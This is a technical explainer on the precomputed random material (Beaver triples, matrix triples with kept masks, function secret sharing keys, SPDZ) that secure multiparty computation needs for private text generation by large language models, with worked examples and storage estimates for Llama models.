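# Precomputed random material for long text generation under secure multiparty computation

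## What a secure multiplication uses up, and why the material is made in advance

Secure multiparty computation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a joint result from private inputs without learning anything about one another's inputs beyond what the result reveals. Many of these protocols split every secret number into random-looking pieces and give each party one piece. The parties can then add secrets with almost no work, but each multiplication of two secrets uses up a fresh set of random numbers prepared beforehand. A large language model carries out billions of multiplications for each word it produces, so making, moving and storing these random numbers takes a large part of the resources needed to run such a model privately.

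An AI developer may own a model whose weights (the numbers that training produced) are secret, while a rival owns a set of secret test prompts. Both want to see how the model answers without showing each other anything else. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers build internal benchmarks at some expense and guard them as a competitive advantage, and that prompts sent to a model owner's server can end up in the next model's training data. Sending the weights to the tester instead would protect the prompts but expose the model.

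One of the solutions tested was multiparty computation between two GPU machines joined by a 24-gigabit-per-second link. Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, took about 12.3 seconds per test item this way, against 0.05 seconds without this protection. Each item requires predicting only the last word of a passage, while an answer of several thousand words needs several thousand such predictions. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, meaning the layout and size of its layers, so only the numbers inside are secret.

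### Secret shares

The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo 2^k. These run from 0 to 2^k − 1, and a sum that passes the top continues from 0. Real systems often use k = 64 because processors handle 64-bit numbers natively. The examples here use k = 8, so values wrap at 256.

To share a secret x between two parties, its owner picks a random number x₁ from 0 to 255, keeps it, and sends the other party x₂ = x − x₁. With x = 12 and x₁ = 200, the second share is 12 − 200 = −188, which wraps to 68. Adding the shares gives 200 + 68 = 268, which wraps to 12. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever x is. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers, so 251 stands for −5.

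Model weights are fractions, but secret sharing needs whole numbers, so protocols usually multiply every value by a fixed power of two and round the result. This is called fixed-point encoding. With 4 fractional bits the factor is 16, so 1.5 becomes 24 and 2.25 becomes 36. *SoK: Truncation Untangled* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025), a survey of this kind of arithmetic, reports that 12 to 16 fractional bits are common. Floating-point numbers, which ordinary machine learning uses, would avoid some rounding problems, but the best protocol the survey found for adding two of them under secret sharing takes 49 rounds of messages.

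Two parties can add fixed-point secrets without exchanging messages. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, the first party computes x₁ + y₁ and the second computes x₂ + y₂, which gives them shares of x + y. Multiplying a secret by a number that both parties know also takes no messages, since each party multiplies its own share by that number.

A product of two secrets is harder:

xy = (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

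The first party can compute x₁y₁ alone and the second can compute x₂y₂ alone. Each of the two middle terms, x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, needs one share from each party, and a party that sent its share to the other would reveal the secret.

### Beaver's triple

The standard way round this comes from *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992; first presented in 1991). The idea is to multiply random numbers first and correct the result once the real ones arrive. Beaver worked with larger groups in which most members are honest, and used points on a random polynomial as shares, but the algebra also works for two parties with additive shares.

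Suppose the parties already hold shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random, c = ab, and neither party knows any of the three. This is a Beaver triple. To multiply x and y, each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The parties exchange the results, so that both now see

d = x − a and e = y − b.

Since x = d + a and y = e + b,

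xy = (d + a)(e + b) = de + d·b + e·a + ab = de + d·b + e·a + c.

The parties can now compute shares of every term on the right. Because d and e are public, each party multiplies its share of b by d and its share of a by e, then adds both results to its share of c. One party, agreed in advance, also adds de. The two totals are shares of xy. Some descriptions use different signs. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Demystifying the Multiverse of MPC Protocols*, open x + a and y + b instead, with the same effect.

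This example multiplies the model owner's weight, 12, by the prompt owner's input, 7, modulo 256. The triple is a = 50, b = 31 and c = 14 (50 × 31 = 1550, which wraps to 14).

| | Model owner's share | Prompt owner's share | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 200 | 68 | 12 (secret) |
| y | 173 | 90 | 7 (secret) |
| a | 180 | 126 | 50 (secret) |
| b | 5 | 26 | 31 (secret) |
| c | 99 | 171 | 14 (secret) |
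| d = x − a | 20 | 198 | 218 (public) |
| e = y − b | 168 | 64 | 232 (public) |
| xy | 85 | 255 | 84 |

The model owner's last entry is 99 + 218·5 + 232·180 + 218·232, which wraps to 85. The prompt owner leaves out the final product and gets 171 + 218·26 + 232·126, which wraps to 255. The two shares add up to 85 + 255 = 340, which wraps to 84, the correct value of 12 × 7. In a real run, the two owners would use their shares directly in the next step of the model without adding them up.

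The prompt owner learns nothing about the weight from seeing d = 218, because each of the 256 possible weights goes with exactly one value of a, and all values of a were equally likely. For example, a is 50 if the weight is 12 and 51 if it is 13. A random number that hides a value in this way is called a mask.

### Why a triple works only once

If the parties reuse the same triple to multiply a weight of 30, the public number is 30 − 50 = −20, which wraps to 236. The prompt owner can subtract the earlier public number to get 236 − 218 = 18, the difference between the two weights. Anyone who knows or guesses one weight can then work out the other. Reuse also exposes the prompts, because the model owner can compute the difference between two inputs hidden by the same b.

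In *ORQ*, a system for analysing private databases, Baum, Buxbaum and colleagues (2025) compare a triple to a one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable as long as no part of the key is used for a second message. Beaver made the same comparison and called the stock of prepared products a "one-time table", with one entry for every multiplication in the computation. Reusing a mask is unsafe only when the value under it changes. The same value under the same mask gives the same public number again, so a fixed weight can safely keep its mask.

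Using each triple only once complicates bookkeeping. Both parties have to mark each triple as used at the same point in the computation, and if a run stops early and they start again with a different prompt, they have to use unused triples.

### Offline and online

A triple does not depend on x or y. Whoever makes it needs to know only the number of multiplications and, if the parties use one large triple for a whole matrix product, the dimensions of the matrices. Both follow from the model's architecture, which the parties already share. The work therefore splits into an offline phase, also called preprocessing, which makes the material and can run days before anyone chooses a prompt, and an online phase, which takes the real inputs and uses up the material. Such material is called correlated randomness, meaning random values, held by different parties, that satisfy a fixed relation such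 as c = ab.

Sun and Makri, in *SoK: Multiparty Computation in the Preprocessing Model*, credit Claudio Orlandi with making preprocessing an independent phase in 2009. Beaver had already moved the computationally heavy multiplications to the front, but as the opening stage of a single run. For Orlandi's protocol, Sun and Makri list 188.4 milliseconds of computing to make one triple and 15.9 milliseconds for the online multiplication that consumes it. Both figures are very old. The design puts the slower work at a time when nobody is waiting. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a system for language models, describes this split as a common starting point for private inference.

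Splitting the work into offline and online phases does not reduce the total, because every triple must still be made and stored until it is used. The term "offline" is slightly misleading (Sun and Makri prefer "preprocessing"), because two parties who make triples together may exchange a great deal of data. If a dealer makes the material instead, the dealer has to send each party its part.

The remaining online work is light by comparison. The parties exchange their shares of d and e and do some local arithmetic. They can batch independent multiplications into the same message, so a whole layer's multiplications may take only one round, but the layers must still be computed in sequence.

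### What the other party might do

Whether this protects the rivals depends on how they behave and what behavior the protocol can withstand. De Viti and colleagues describe the standard types of party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from everything it receives. A malicious party may also send false values or stop taking part.

Beaver's multiplication is safe against the first type only. If the prompt owner adds 1 to its share of d before sending it, and uses the altered d in its own computation, the parties end up with shares of (x + 1)y. The prompt owner has then changed a weight it cannot see, and the model owner cannot detect the change. Protocols for malicious parties detect such changes by attaching a check value, called an authentication tag, to every share, which requires more material. Rajore and colleagues note that the most efficient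 systems assume semi-honest behaviour. That is a strong assumption when the parties are competitors with money at stake.

Another danger is collusion, in which parties that the protocol treats as separate pool what they know. Suppose a dealer made the triple in the table and tells the prompt owner that a was 50. The prompt owner can add 50 to the public d, 218, and the sum wraps to 12, the secret weight. No tag would catch this, because nobody deviated from the multiplication protocol. Many fast protocols use three or more computing parties and are safe as long as a majority of them is honest. Two rivals on their own cannot rely on an honest majority, because each must allow for the other being dishonest.

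### Comparisons and rounding need their own material

Triples are enough to compute the matrix products that make up most of a language model's arithmetic. The model also compares numbers, for instance in its activation functions (the non-linear steps between matrix products). The top bit of a number shows whether it is negative, and no short formula of additions and multiplications modulo 2^k extracts that bit from two shares.

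One approach runs the comparison on individual bits, as a circuit of exclusive-or (XOR) and AND gates. The two parties hold each bit as a pair of pieces whose XOR is the secret bit. XOR acts as addition, and each party can compute it locally. AND acts as multiplication, so every AND gate uses up a bit triple, a Beaver triple made of single bits. Baum and colleagues work through a comparison of two 4-bit numbers that takes three rounds of messages.

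Bit triples come from oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages and the sender does not learn which. Suppose the sender holds a bit v and a random bit r, and offers the messages r and r XOR v. A receiver whose secret choice bit is u gets r XOR (u AND v). The two now hold XOR shares of u AND v, a cross term that neither could compute alone. Repeating this over the bits of larger numbers yields ordinary triples, so the parties often make everything else from oblivious transfers. The main alternative, according to De Viti and colleagues, is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

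The second approach uses more storage and far fewer messages. A function secret sharing key lets a party evaluate, alone, its share of a hidden function at a public point. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) applies such keys to the question whether a secret is negative. Take its example of x = −5, stored as 251, with a mask r = 100. The parties open x + r = 351, which wraps to 95. The top bit of x is the XOR of three bits:

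- the top bit of the public 95, which is 0
- the top bit of the mask 100, which is 0 and which the parties hold as shares
- whether the lower seven bits of 95 are smaller than those of 100, which they are, so 1

The result is 1, so x is negative. For the third bit, the parties use the key, which encodes the test "smaller than 100?" without revealing the 100. Each party gets a share of the answer with no further messages.

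In principle, a table with one entry per possible input would also work, but real comparisons run on 63-bit numbers, so the table would need 2^63 entries. The key needs roughly one 128-bit word per input bit, or about a kilobyte, while a party's part of an ordinary 64-bit triple takes 24 bytes. Like a triple, a key can be used only once, because it encodes a particular mask. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) explains that using the same mask for a second input reveals the difference between the two inputs.

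Fixed-point multiplication also requires a step called truncation, which restores the scale of the product. With 4 fractional bits, 1.5 and 2.25 are stored as 24 and 36. Their product, 864, has 8 fractional bits, so it is divided by 16 to give 54, which represents 3.375. Without truncation, the numbers would soon overflow. But dividing each share separately can give the wrong result. Suppose the secret 12 is shared modulo 256 as 200 and 68. Dividing each share by 4 gives 50 and 17, which add up to 67 instead of 3, because the sum of the original shares wraps past 256 and the sum of the smaller ones does not. *CrypTen* (2021), an early library for private machine learning, corrects for this by computing a share of the number of wraps.

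In a shortcut for two parties, one party divides its share as before, while the other negates its share, divides it, and negates the result. Here that gives 50 − 47 = 3. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues describe the result as off by at most one unit with very high probability, provided the secret is small compared with 2^k. Otherwise, the error can be huge. Exact truncation avoids this risk, but it generally needs bit-level circuits like those used for comparisons, so it also consumes material.

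### A fresh supply for every token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next.

At every layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. Attention lets a token draw on earlier ones by multiplying its query with the keys of all tokens so far and using the results to weight their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Under secret sharing, each party keeps its own shares of the cache because the vectors depend on both the weights and the prompt.

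The cache saves recomputation, but every decoding step still needs new material, because the new token's vectors pass through all the layers and are new secrets that need new masks. The multiplications by weights need the same amount of material for each token, while attention needs more as the text gets longer. In a layer whose vectors have w entries, the token at position t takes about t·w multiplications to compare its query with the keys and another t·w to combine the values, all between two secrets. Token 2,000 therefore needs twenty times as many of these multiplications as token 100. If the parties use matrix triples, the dimensions also change at every step, so a triple made for one position does not directly fit another.

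Zhang and colleagues observe that most earlier private systems were built for a single pass over a known input, or at most for one next token. The offline phase can then produce exactly the amount of material needed. For a long answer, nobody knows that amount beforehand, because the model keeps generating until it produces an end marker. The rivals can prepare enough for a maximum length and keep any unused triples, since these have revealed nothing. Or they can prepare less and risk a halt in the middle of an answer while somebody makes more.

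Stopping early also weakens privacy, because both parties learn how long the answer was. Baum and colleagues deal with the same problem in databases by always computing for the worst-case size, so that the amount of work reveals nothing about the data. For a language model, that would mean generating every answer to the maximum length and using up material on tokens that nobody will read.

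## Counting the material for a 2,000-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose the rivals set the maximum length at 2,000 tokens and run Llama 2 7B, the model in Rajore and colleagues' test. The model's dimensions then determine the amount of material. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is the number of entries in the vectors it works on. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists both figures, along with 32 attention heads per layer. The heads calculate attention in parallel, each on 128 of the 4,096 entries. Every layer also has a feed-forward part that widens the vector to 11,008 entries and narrows it again. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists the 11,008 figure and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

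The sizes below are for the material one party must hold, with 8 bytes per number and every share stored in full. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. The model generates the 2,000 tokens from an almost empty prompt.

### Multiplying by the weights

| Step | Weights |
|---|---|
| Four attention matrices (query, key, value, output): 4 × 4,096² | 67,108,864 |
| Three feed-forward matrices (gate, up, down): 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 135,266,304 |
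| One layer | 202,375,168 |
| 32 layers | 6,476,005,376 |
| Output matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary: 4,096 × 32,000 | 131,072,000 |
| Total | 6,607,077,376 |

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the same rule for the layers of Llama-type models: depth × (4 × width² + 3 × width × feed-forward width). The total excludes the table that turns each token into its first vector. A fully private lookup in that table would add about 2 percent.

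Decoding uses each weight in one multiplication per token, so a token needs about 6.6 billion multiplications. If each multiplication takes one ordinary 24-byte triple, a party uses 159 GB per token and 317 terabytes (TB) for the whole answer. Over the 24-gigabit link in Rajore and colleagues' test, a dealer would need 53 seconds to send one party the triples for one token, and more than 29 hours for the whole answer.

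### Matrix triples

Most of this material is wasted because ordinary triples mask the same number repeatedly. A matrix-vector product multiplies each entry of the vector by thousands of weights, and each multiplication uses a new mask for that entry. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) extended Beaver's triple to whole matrices so that each entry gets one mask for the entire product.

Let W be a secret weight matrix and v a secret input vector. The parties hold shares of a random matrix A of the same shape as W, a random vector b of the same length as v, and the product c = Ab. They open two differences:

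D = W − A and e = v − b.

Since v = e + b and W = D + A,

Wv = We + Wb = We + Db + Ab = We + Db + c.

D and e are public, so each party multiplies its share of W by e and its share of b by D, then adds both products to its share of c to get a share of Wv.

For a square matrix of width 4,096, ordinary triples take 3 × 4,096² numbers, or about 50.3 million. The matrix triple takes 4,096² for A and 4,096 each for b and c, or about 16.8 million, which is only a threefold saving. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) notes that, in general, matrix triples greatly reduce communication when both factors are large matrices, but that communication for a matrix times a vector stays on the same order as with the naive method. Prefill can use one A for all the tokens of the prompt, but decoding handles one vector at a time, so a new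 matrix triple for each token would still take about 53 GB per token.

### Keeping the mask on the weights

The weights are the same for every token, so the parties can keep A and open D only once. The example from the first section, modulo 256, shows how. The weight was 12, its mask 50 and the public difference 218. The first input, 7, had the mask 31. If the next input is 9, whoever makes the triples draws a new mask for it, say 77, and computes 50 × 77 = 3,850, which wraps to 10. The parties open 9 − 77, which wraps to 188. The weight's public difference is still 218. The product is

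12·188 + 218·77 + 10,

which wraps to 108, or 12 × 9. In the real protocol the 12 and the 77 exist only as shares.

For Llama 2 7B, the shares of A take 8 × 6.6 billion bytes, about 53 GB, once. After that, each token needs only vectors. The query, key and value matrices all multiply the same input, so one mask serves all three. The gate and up matrices also have a common input. Per layer, the new material is:

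- input masks: 4,096 for query, key and value together, 4,096 for the attention output matrix, 4,096 for gate and up together, and 11,008 for down, which makes 23,296
- products c: five vectors of 4,096 and two of 11,008, which makes 42,496

Together that is 65,792 numbers per layer. The 32 layers, plus 36,096 numbers for the output matrix, require 2,141,440 numbers, or 17.1 megabytes (MB), per token. A separate input mask for every matrix would raise this to 20.3 MB. At 17.1 MB per token, a 2,000-token answer uses 34 GB on top of the initial 53 GB, instead of 317 TB.

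### Why the reuse is safe

A fixed weight can keep its mask because it gives the same public number every time. A proof that a whole answer stays safe must account for everything the prompt owner receives over 2,000 tokens. The prompt owner has its own shares of W, A and every b and c, each a uniformly random number by itself. It also sees D and one vector e per token.

D equals W − A, and the prompt owner does not know the model owner's share of A. That share is uniformly random, so D is equally likely to be any matrix, whatever W is. Likewise, the model owner's unknown share of each new b makes each e equally likely to be any vector, whatever the input was. These unknown shares are independent of one another, so D and all the e vectors together have the same probability distribution for every possible set of weights and sequence of inputs, and the prompt owner can infer nothing from them.

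Mohassel and Zhang also keep a mask on fixed values, but because they train models, the fixed values are the data, not the weights. They mask the data set once, at the start, and use the result in every later pass.

The model owner, however, knows W, so it can subtract D from W and recover A. This does no harm as long as the inputs have fresh masks, because the model owner would need c to get from A to b, and it has only a random share of c. Sen, Ma and Borcea (2025) work through this case in *CryptGNN*, a system for private inference on graphs, and reach the same conclusion.

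*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this. A third party sends A to the model owner, who sends D to the user, and the weights never need to be split into shares. For each token, the third party then deals only shares of b and c. The third party must still not collude with the user, who could recover the entire model from A and D.

### What breaks the proof

If the model owner updates the weights but keeps the masks, the old and new public differences reveal the exact change to every weight. Each changed matrix therefore needs a new mask, but unchanged matrices can keep theirs. A full retraining requires another 53 GB. Two different matrices can never share a mask, even within the same model.

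Repeating an input mask is worse for the prompt owner. If two tokens enter the first layer under the same mask b, the model owner learns the difference between their vectors, which come from its own table. With 32,000 tokens, the model owner can check all of the about a billion ordered pairs, and a difference of 4,096 entries would normally identify the pair. If the two tokens are equal, the difference is zero. The prompt owner, who knows its own tokens, also learns differences between rows of the secret table.

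Building new masks from reused material can also leak information about the inputs. In *CryptGNN*, Sen and colleagues keep the weight mask and try to avoid generating fresh input masks for every request. They start from a stock of mask vectors with matching products and build new masks by adding up multiples of these vectors, using coefficients that all computing parties know. Each new mask is unknown by itself, but two of them can be related. Suppose a stock of a single vector b yields the masks 3b and 5b, and the parties open v₁ − 3b and v₂ − 5b. Five times the first minus three times the second is 5v₁ − 3v₂, with no mask left. The same happens with a larger stock once the number of masks exceeds the number of vectors they came from. In *CryptGNN*, a request can be as large as the stock, so a second request of that size already reveals such combinations. The paper's security proof does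 not address this relation between requests.

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, found a leak of this type in an earlier scheme called Slalom at the Carnival, which also derived fresh masks from reusable public structure. Their own system hides inputs, but not weights, from a server that runs an open model. It also builds masks from prepared vectors, but only the client knows which few vectors went into each mask. Its privacy relies on a standard assumption that those vectors are hard to identify.

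### What the maker has to remember

The maker still needs A to make the next c, so it must either store the 53 GB or keep a short seed and regenerate the matrix from it. The computing parties can delete their shares of A once D is open, because the formula above no longer uses them, but they must keep D and their shares of W. If the parties make the triples themselves, without a dealer, they must also keep their shares of A.

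Keeping the masks makes a dealer a risk for longer. A dealer can erase everything after delivering ordinary triples, but if the masks are kept, it has to store A for as long as the model is in use. Anyone who steals A in that time can combine it with the D on the prompt owner's disk to recover the whole model.

Reducing the storage does not reduce the maker's computation. Computing each c = Ab takes as many multiplications as running the weight matrices without any protection, about 6.6 billion per token. Merbaum and colleagues point out the same problem in an earlier system, Slalom, which prepares each masked product with a separate full multiplication. Unlike the model, the maker can draw all 2,000 vectors b in advance and multiply them by A in one large batch, which GPUs do far more efficiently than 2,000 separate steps.

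*LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) reduces this work by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. Two matrices of 4,096 × 1,024 have 8.4 million in total, which halves both the size of the mask and the number of multiplications the maker performs. The material per token grows from 8,192 numbers to 10,240, because the vector between the two matrices needs its own product and mask. On models much smaller than Llama, the method cut the time of the offline phase by up to 88 percent. The drawback for the rivals is that the thinner matrices only approximate the original, so the tester would be measuring a slightly different model.

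### Attention and the growing cache

At position t, attention takes 2t × 4,096 multiplications per layer, half of them for the keys and half for the values. Adding up all positions from 1 to 2,000 gives

32 × 4,096 × 2,000 × 2,001 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹¹ multiplications.

The number for attention is only 4 percent of the number for the weights, but at 24 bytes each, the material takes up 12.6 TB. Once the weights need just 87 GB, attention requires far more material than they do.

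Cached keys and values never change, so their masks can stay in place for the rest of the answer, and the proof is the same as for the weights. Zheng and colleagues do this in *PermLLM*. At each step the parties mask and open only the new key and value, then append the resulting differences to those they opened before. The third party appends the new masks to its list and multiplies the whole list by the fresh mask for the query.

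At position t, one layer needs:

- 8,192 masks for the new key and value
- 4,096 masks for the query
- 32t products for the scores, one per head and cached token
- 32t masks for the attention weights calculated from those scores
- 4,096 products for the attention output

The sum is 16,384 + 64t numbers per layer at position t. Over 32 layers and 2,000 positions, that comes to 5.1 billion numbers, or 41 GB. The 64t term accounts for 33 GB. From about position 790 onward, each token needs more new material for attention than for all the weight matrices combined.

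| Material for 2,000 tokens, per party | Ordinary triples | New matrix triples at every step | Matrix triples with kept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 317 TB | 106 TB | 87 GB |
| Attention | 12.6 TB | 4.2 TB | 41 GB |
| Total | 330 TB | 110 TB | 128 GB |

These figures assume that the system has a cache. *Cachemir* (2026) notes that CipherGPT, an early two-party system for language models, does not support one and repeats much computation. Without a cache, the model reprocesses every earlier token at each step, so it makes about 2 million token passes instead of 2,000. Even if the system keeps its weight masks, the per-token vectors would then grow from 34 GB to about 34 TB.

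Keeping the cache masks also limits how the rivals can reuse leftover material. The 17 MB portions for the weights are interchangeable, so any that remain after a short answer can serve the next prompt, but the attention material is tied to one cache. If an answer stops at token 600, the material for position 601 includes products with masks that the parties have already used on the first 600 keys. A new prompt cannot reuse those masks from position 1, because that would reveal the differences between the old keys and the new ones. The rivals could start the new prompt at position 601 and ignore the earlier entries, but the cache would then be longer than they need. It is simpler to discard the leftover attention material and prepare each conversation separately.

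### The savings in a working system

Zheng and colleagues compared *PermLLM* with MPCFormer, an earlier system that runs on the CrypTen library and does not keep weight masks. For one layer of width 4,096, they measured 3,073.79 megabytes of traffic for MPCFormer and 0.49 for *PermLLM*. The paper prints the unit as "Mb", but arithmetic suggests megabytes of 2²⁰ bytes. A layer whose feed-forward part is four times its width has 12 × 4,096² weights. If each of the two parties sends its 8-byte share of every masked weight, the traffic is exactly 3,072 of these megabytes. For width 768, the same calculation gives 108, and the measured figure was 108.32. Nearly all of MPCFormer's traffic therefore came from opening the same weights under new masks.

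*PermLLM* ran ChatGLM-6B, a model with about 6 billion weights, at roughly 3 seconds per token over a 1-gigabit link with a 10-millisecond round trip. Zheng and colleagues report that the speed stayed constant regardless of the number of preceding tokens. But they tested prompts of 6 to 62 tokens and generated 20 more, so no run went past position 82. At Llama 2 7B's dimensions, attention needs about 5.5 MB of new material at position 82 and 37 MB at position 2,000. Constant speed over the first 82 positions is therefore weak evidence that speed would stay constant in long answers.

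The proof above does not fully cover *PermLLM* as implemented, either. To suit GPUs, the implementation uses floating-point numbers and masks about 100 times as large as the values they hide, instead of uniformly random whole numbers, so an opened value reveals a little about the secret. Zheng and colleagues say whole numbers would also work, but more slowly.

### Operations that no matrix triple covers

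The feed-forward part applies a curved activation function to each of its 11,008 gate values, for a total of 352,256 evaluations per token over 32 layers. Attention turns scores into weights with softmax, which takes the exponential of every score. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, that is 1,024 exponentials per token for each token of context. The two counts are equal at position 344. At position 2,000, attention takes about 2 million exponentials per token.

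Over the whole answer, the model evaluates 705 million activations and 2.05 billion exponentials. Keeping a mask doesn't help with any of them, because each value is new, so *FuseFSS* draws an independent mask for each one. If each evaluation needs one comparison key of a kilobyte, these 2.75 billion evaluations would take about 2.75 TB, more than twenty times the material for all the matrix products. This is a rough estimate, because an exponential may need several comparisons and a comparison of shorter numbers needs a smaller key.

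*PermLLM* avoids these keys. It secretly shuffles the values and shows them to the user, who computes the function in the clear. This needs only a few random numbers per value. But the user sees every value at each such step, without knowing its position, and the security argument depends on how hard it is to guess the order.

Among the smaller items, multiplying the gate and up values element by element takes another 352,256 ordinary triples per token, or 17 GB over the answer. Softmax also needs about 1,024 comparisons per token of context to find the largest scores, and 1,024 divisions per token. Each token passes through 65 normalisation steps, each with an inverse square root.

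Truncation restores the scale after a product, and the full answer needs 5.1 billion truncations. For each token, the weight matrices produce 1.39 million results to truncate, and attention adds 131,072 outputs and 1,024 scores for every token of context. Each party can truncate its own share without using any material, but this shortcut occasionally causes a large error. Mohassel and Zhang prove that the probability is at most 2⁻³¹ for 64-bit numbers and products below 2³². That was negligible in their training runs, but over 5.1 billion truncations it allows about two large errors per answer. A key or value damaged this way stays in the cache until the answer is complete.

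Tighter limits on the size of the values would lower the risk. Otherwise the parties need a method that uses prepared randomness. Tang and colleagues describe one that takes three random shared numbers per value. For 5.1 billion values, that is 122 GB, almost as much as all the matrix triples with kept masks.

### Redoing the count for another model

In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, d is the width, f is the feed-forward width, h is the number of heads, V is the vocabulary size, n is the total number of tokens including the prompt, and k is the number of entries in one token's keys in one layer. In Llama 2 7B, k equals d. In Llama 3.1 70B, groups of eight heads share the same keys and values, so k is d/8. That model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 64 heads and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its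 feed-forward width as 28,672.

| Per party, with n = 2,000 | Formula | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token, N | L(2d² + 2dk + 3df) + dV | 6.6 billion | 69.5 billion |
| Ordinary triples per token, in bytes | 24N | 159 GB | 1.67 TB |
| Weight masks, once, in bytes | 8N | 53 GB | 556 GB |
| Further material for weights per token, in bytes | 8[L(6d + 2k + 3f) + d + V] | 17 MB | 89 MB |
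| Attention multiplications in total | Ld·n(n + 1) | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| Attention material with kept masks, in bytes | 8L[(2d + 2k)n + h·n(n + 1)] | 41 GB | 188 GB |
| Activation values per token | Lf | 352,256 | 2.3 million |
| Exponentials at position t | Lht | 1,024t | 5,120t |

The larger model has more than ten times the weights but needs only about five times as much material per token once the weight masks are in place, because vectors grow more slowly than matrices.

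Length matters more for attention. Llama 2 7B needs 148 GB of attention material at 4,000 tokens, compared with 41 GB at 2,000. A prompt has a similar effect, because its tokens stay in the cache. With a 500-token prompt before the 2,000-token answer, n is 2,500 and the number of attention multiplications rises by 56 percent. Models without attention can avoid this growth. *FESC* (2026) uses a different architecture and reports a triple count proportional to length.

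In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose there are E experts of feed-forward width g. The one-time mask must cover all of them, so 3df in the first formula becomes 3dEg, plus dE for the router. The material per token changes from 6d + 2k + 3f to 5d + 2k + E + m(d + 3g), where m is the number of experts the parties run. This count leaves out the final step, which weights and adds the experts' outputs.

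m depends on what the rivals are willing to reveal. An ordinary server runs only the experts the router picked. If the rivals do the same, both learn which experts handled each token, and that choice depends on the prompt. The straightforward way to hide it is to run every expert and multiply the unwanted results by secret zeros. For a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token, this multiplies the material the experts need per token by 32, along with the number of activation values and the work of making the triples.

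## SPDZ: the rivals make the triples themselves

Two rivals who trust no third party can make their own triples in a way that exposes cheating. The best-known method is SPDZ. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) introduced it. SPDZ protects an honest party even if all the others are malicious and collude, so with two parties it protects each rival from the other.

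SPDZ computes modulo a large prime instead of 2^k, because its checks only work if every number except zero has an inverse. Real systems use primes of 64 or 128 bits, but the examples below use 101.

### Making triples under encryption

SPDZ uses "somewhat" homomorphic encryption, which allows many additions of encrypted numbers but only one multiplication before the ciphertext's noise (random values that hide the number) grows too large. Either rival can encrypt with their shared public key, but they split the matching secret key, so neither can decrypt alone. They create the keys with a separate secure protocol, which they run only once.

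The rivals then make a triple in five steps:

1. Each party picks a random share of a and a random share of b, encrypts both and sends the ciphertexts to the other.
2. Each party proves that its ciphertexts are well formed.
3. Both add up the ciphertexts, which gives encryptions of a and b. Neither party knows either number.
4. Both multiply these two ciphertexts to get an encryption of c = ab.
5. Together they turn the encrypted c into shares.

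They cannot decrypt c itself, since that would reveal it. Suppose a = 50 and b = 31, so c is 1,550, which wraps to 35. The model owner picks a random 60 and the prompt owner a random 17. They exchange encryptions of these numbers, add them to the encrypted c, and jointly decrypt 35 + 60 + 17, which wraps to 11. The model owner takes 11 − 60 as its share, which wraps to 52. The prompt owner takes −17, which wraps to 84. The shares add up to 136, which wraps to 35. Neither party can work out c from the public 11, because each knows only one of the two random numbers.

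The ciphertext of c has already been through the one multiplication it allows, but the parties need another to authenticate c. So they encrypt the public 11 and subtract the encrypted 60 and 17, which gives a new ciphertext of c that they can multiply. In the 2012 implementation, one ciphertext held about 12,000 numbers, so each pass through the steps made thousands of triples.

The proofs in step 2 stop a malicious party from sending a ciphertext with far too much noise or building its "random" number from the other party's ciphertext. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the sender knows the encrypted number and that the noise is small, without revealing the number or the noise.

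In a simplified version, the sender encrypts a second random value with much more noise and sends that too. The receiver tosses a coin. On tails, the sender reveals the second value and its noise. On heads, it reveals only the sum of the two values and the sum of their noise. The receiver encrypts the revealed value with the revealed noise, compares the result with the ciphertexts it holds, and checks the size of the noise. A sender with a malformed ciphertext can prepare a passing answer for only one side of the coin. SPDZ combines 40 ciphertexts and 40 coin tosses in one proof, with 79 auxiliary ciphertexts, so cheating succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

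### Tags that expose tampering

Beaver's protocol on its own lets the prompt owner add 1 to a secret weight unnoticed. SPDZ prevents this with a random global key α, which the parties hold only as shares. For every secret x, they also hold shares of its authentication tag, αx. To make the tags for a triple, they multiply the encrypted α by each of the encrypted a, b and c, and turn the results into shares as before.

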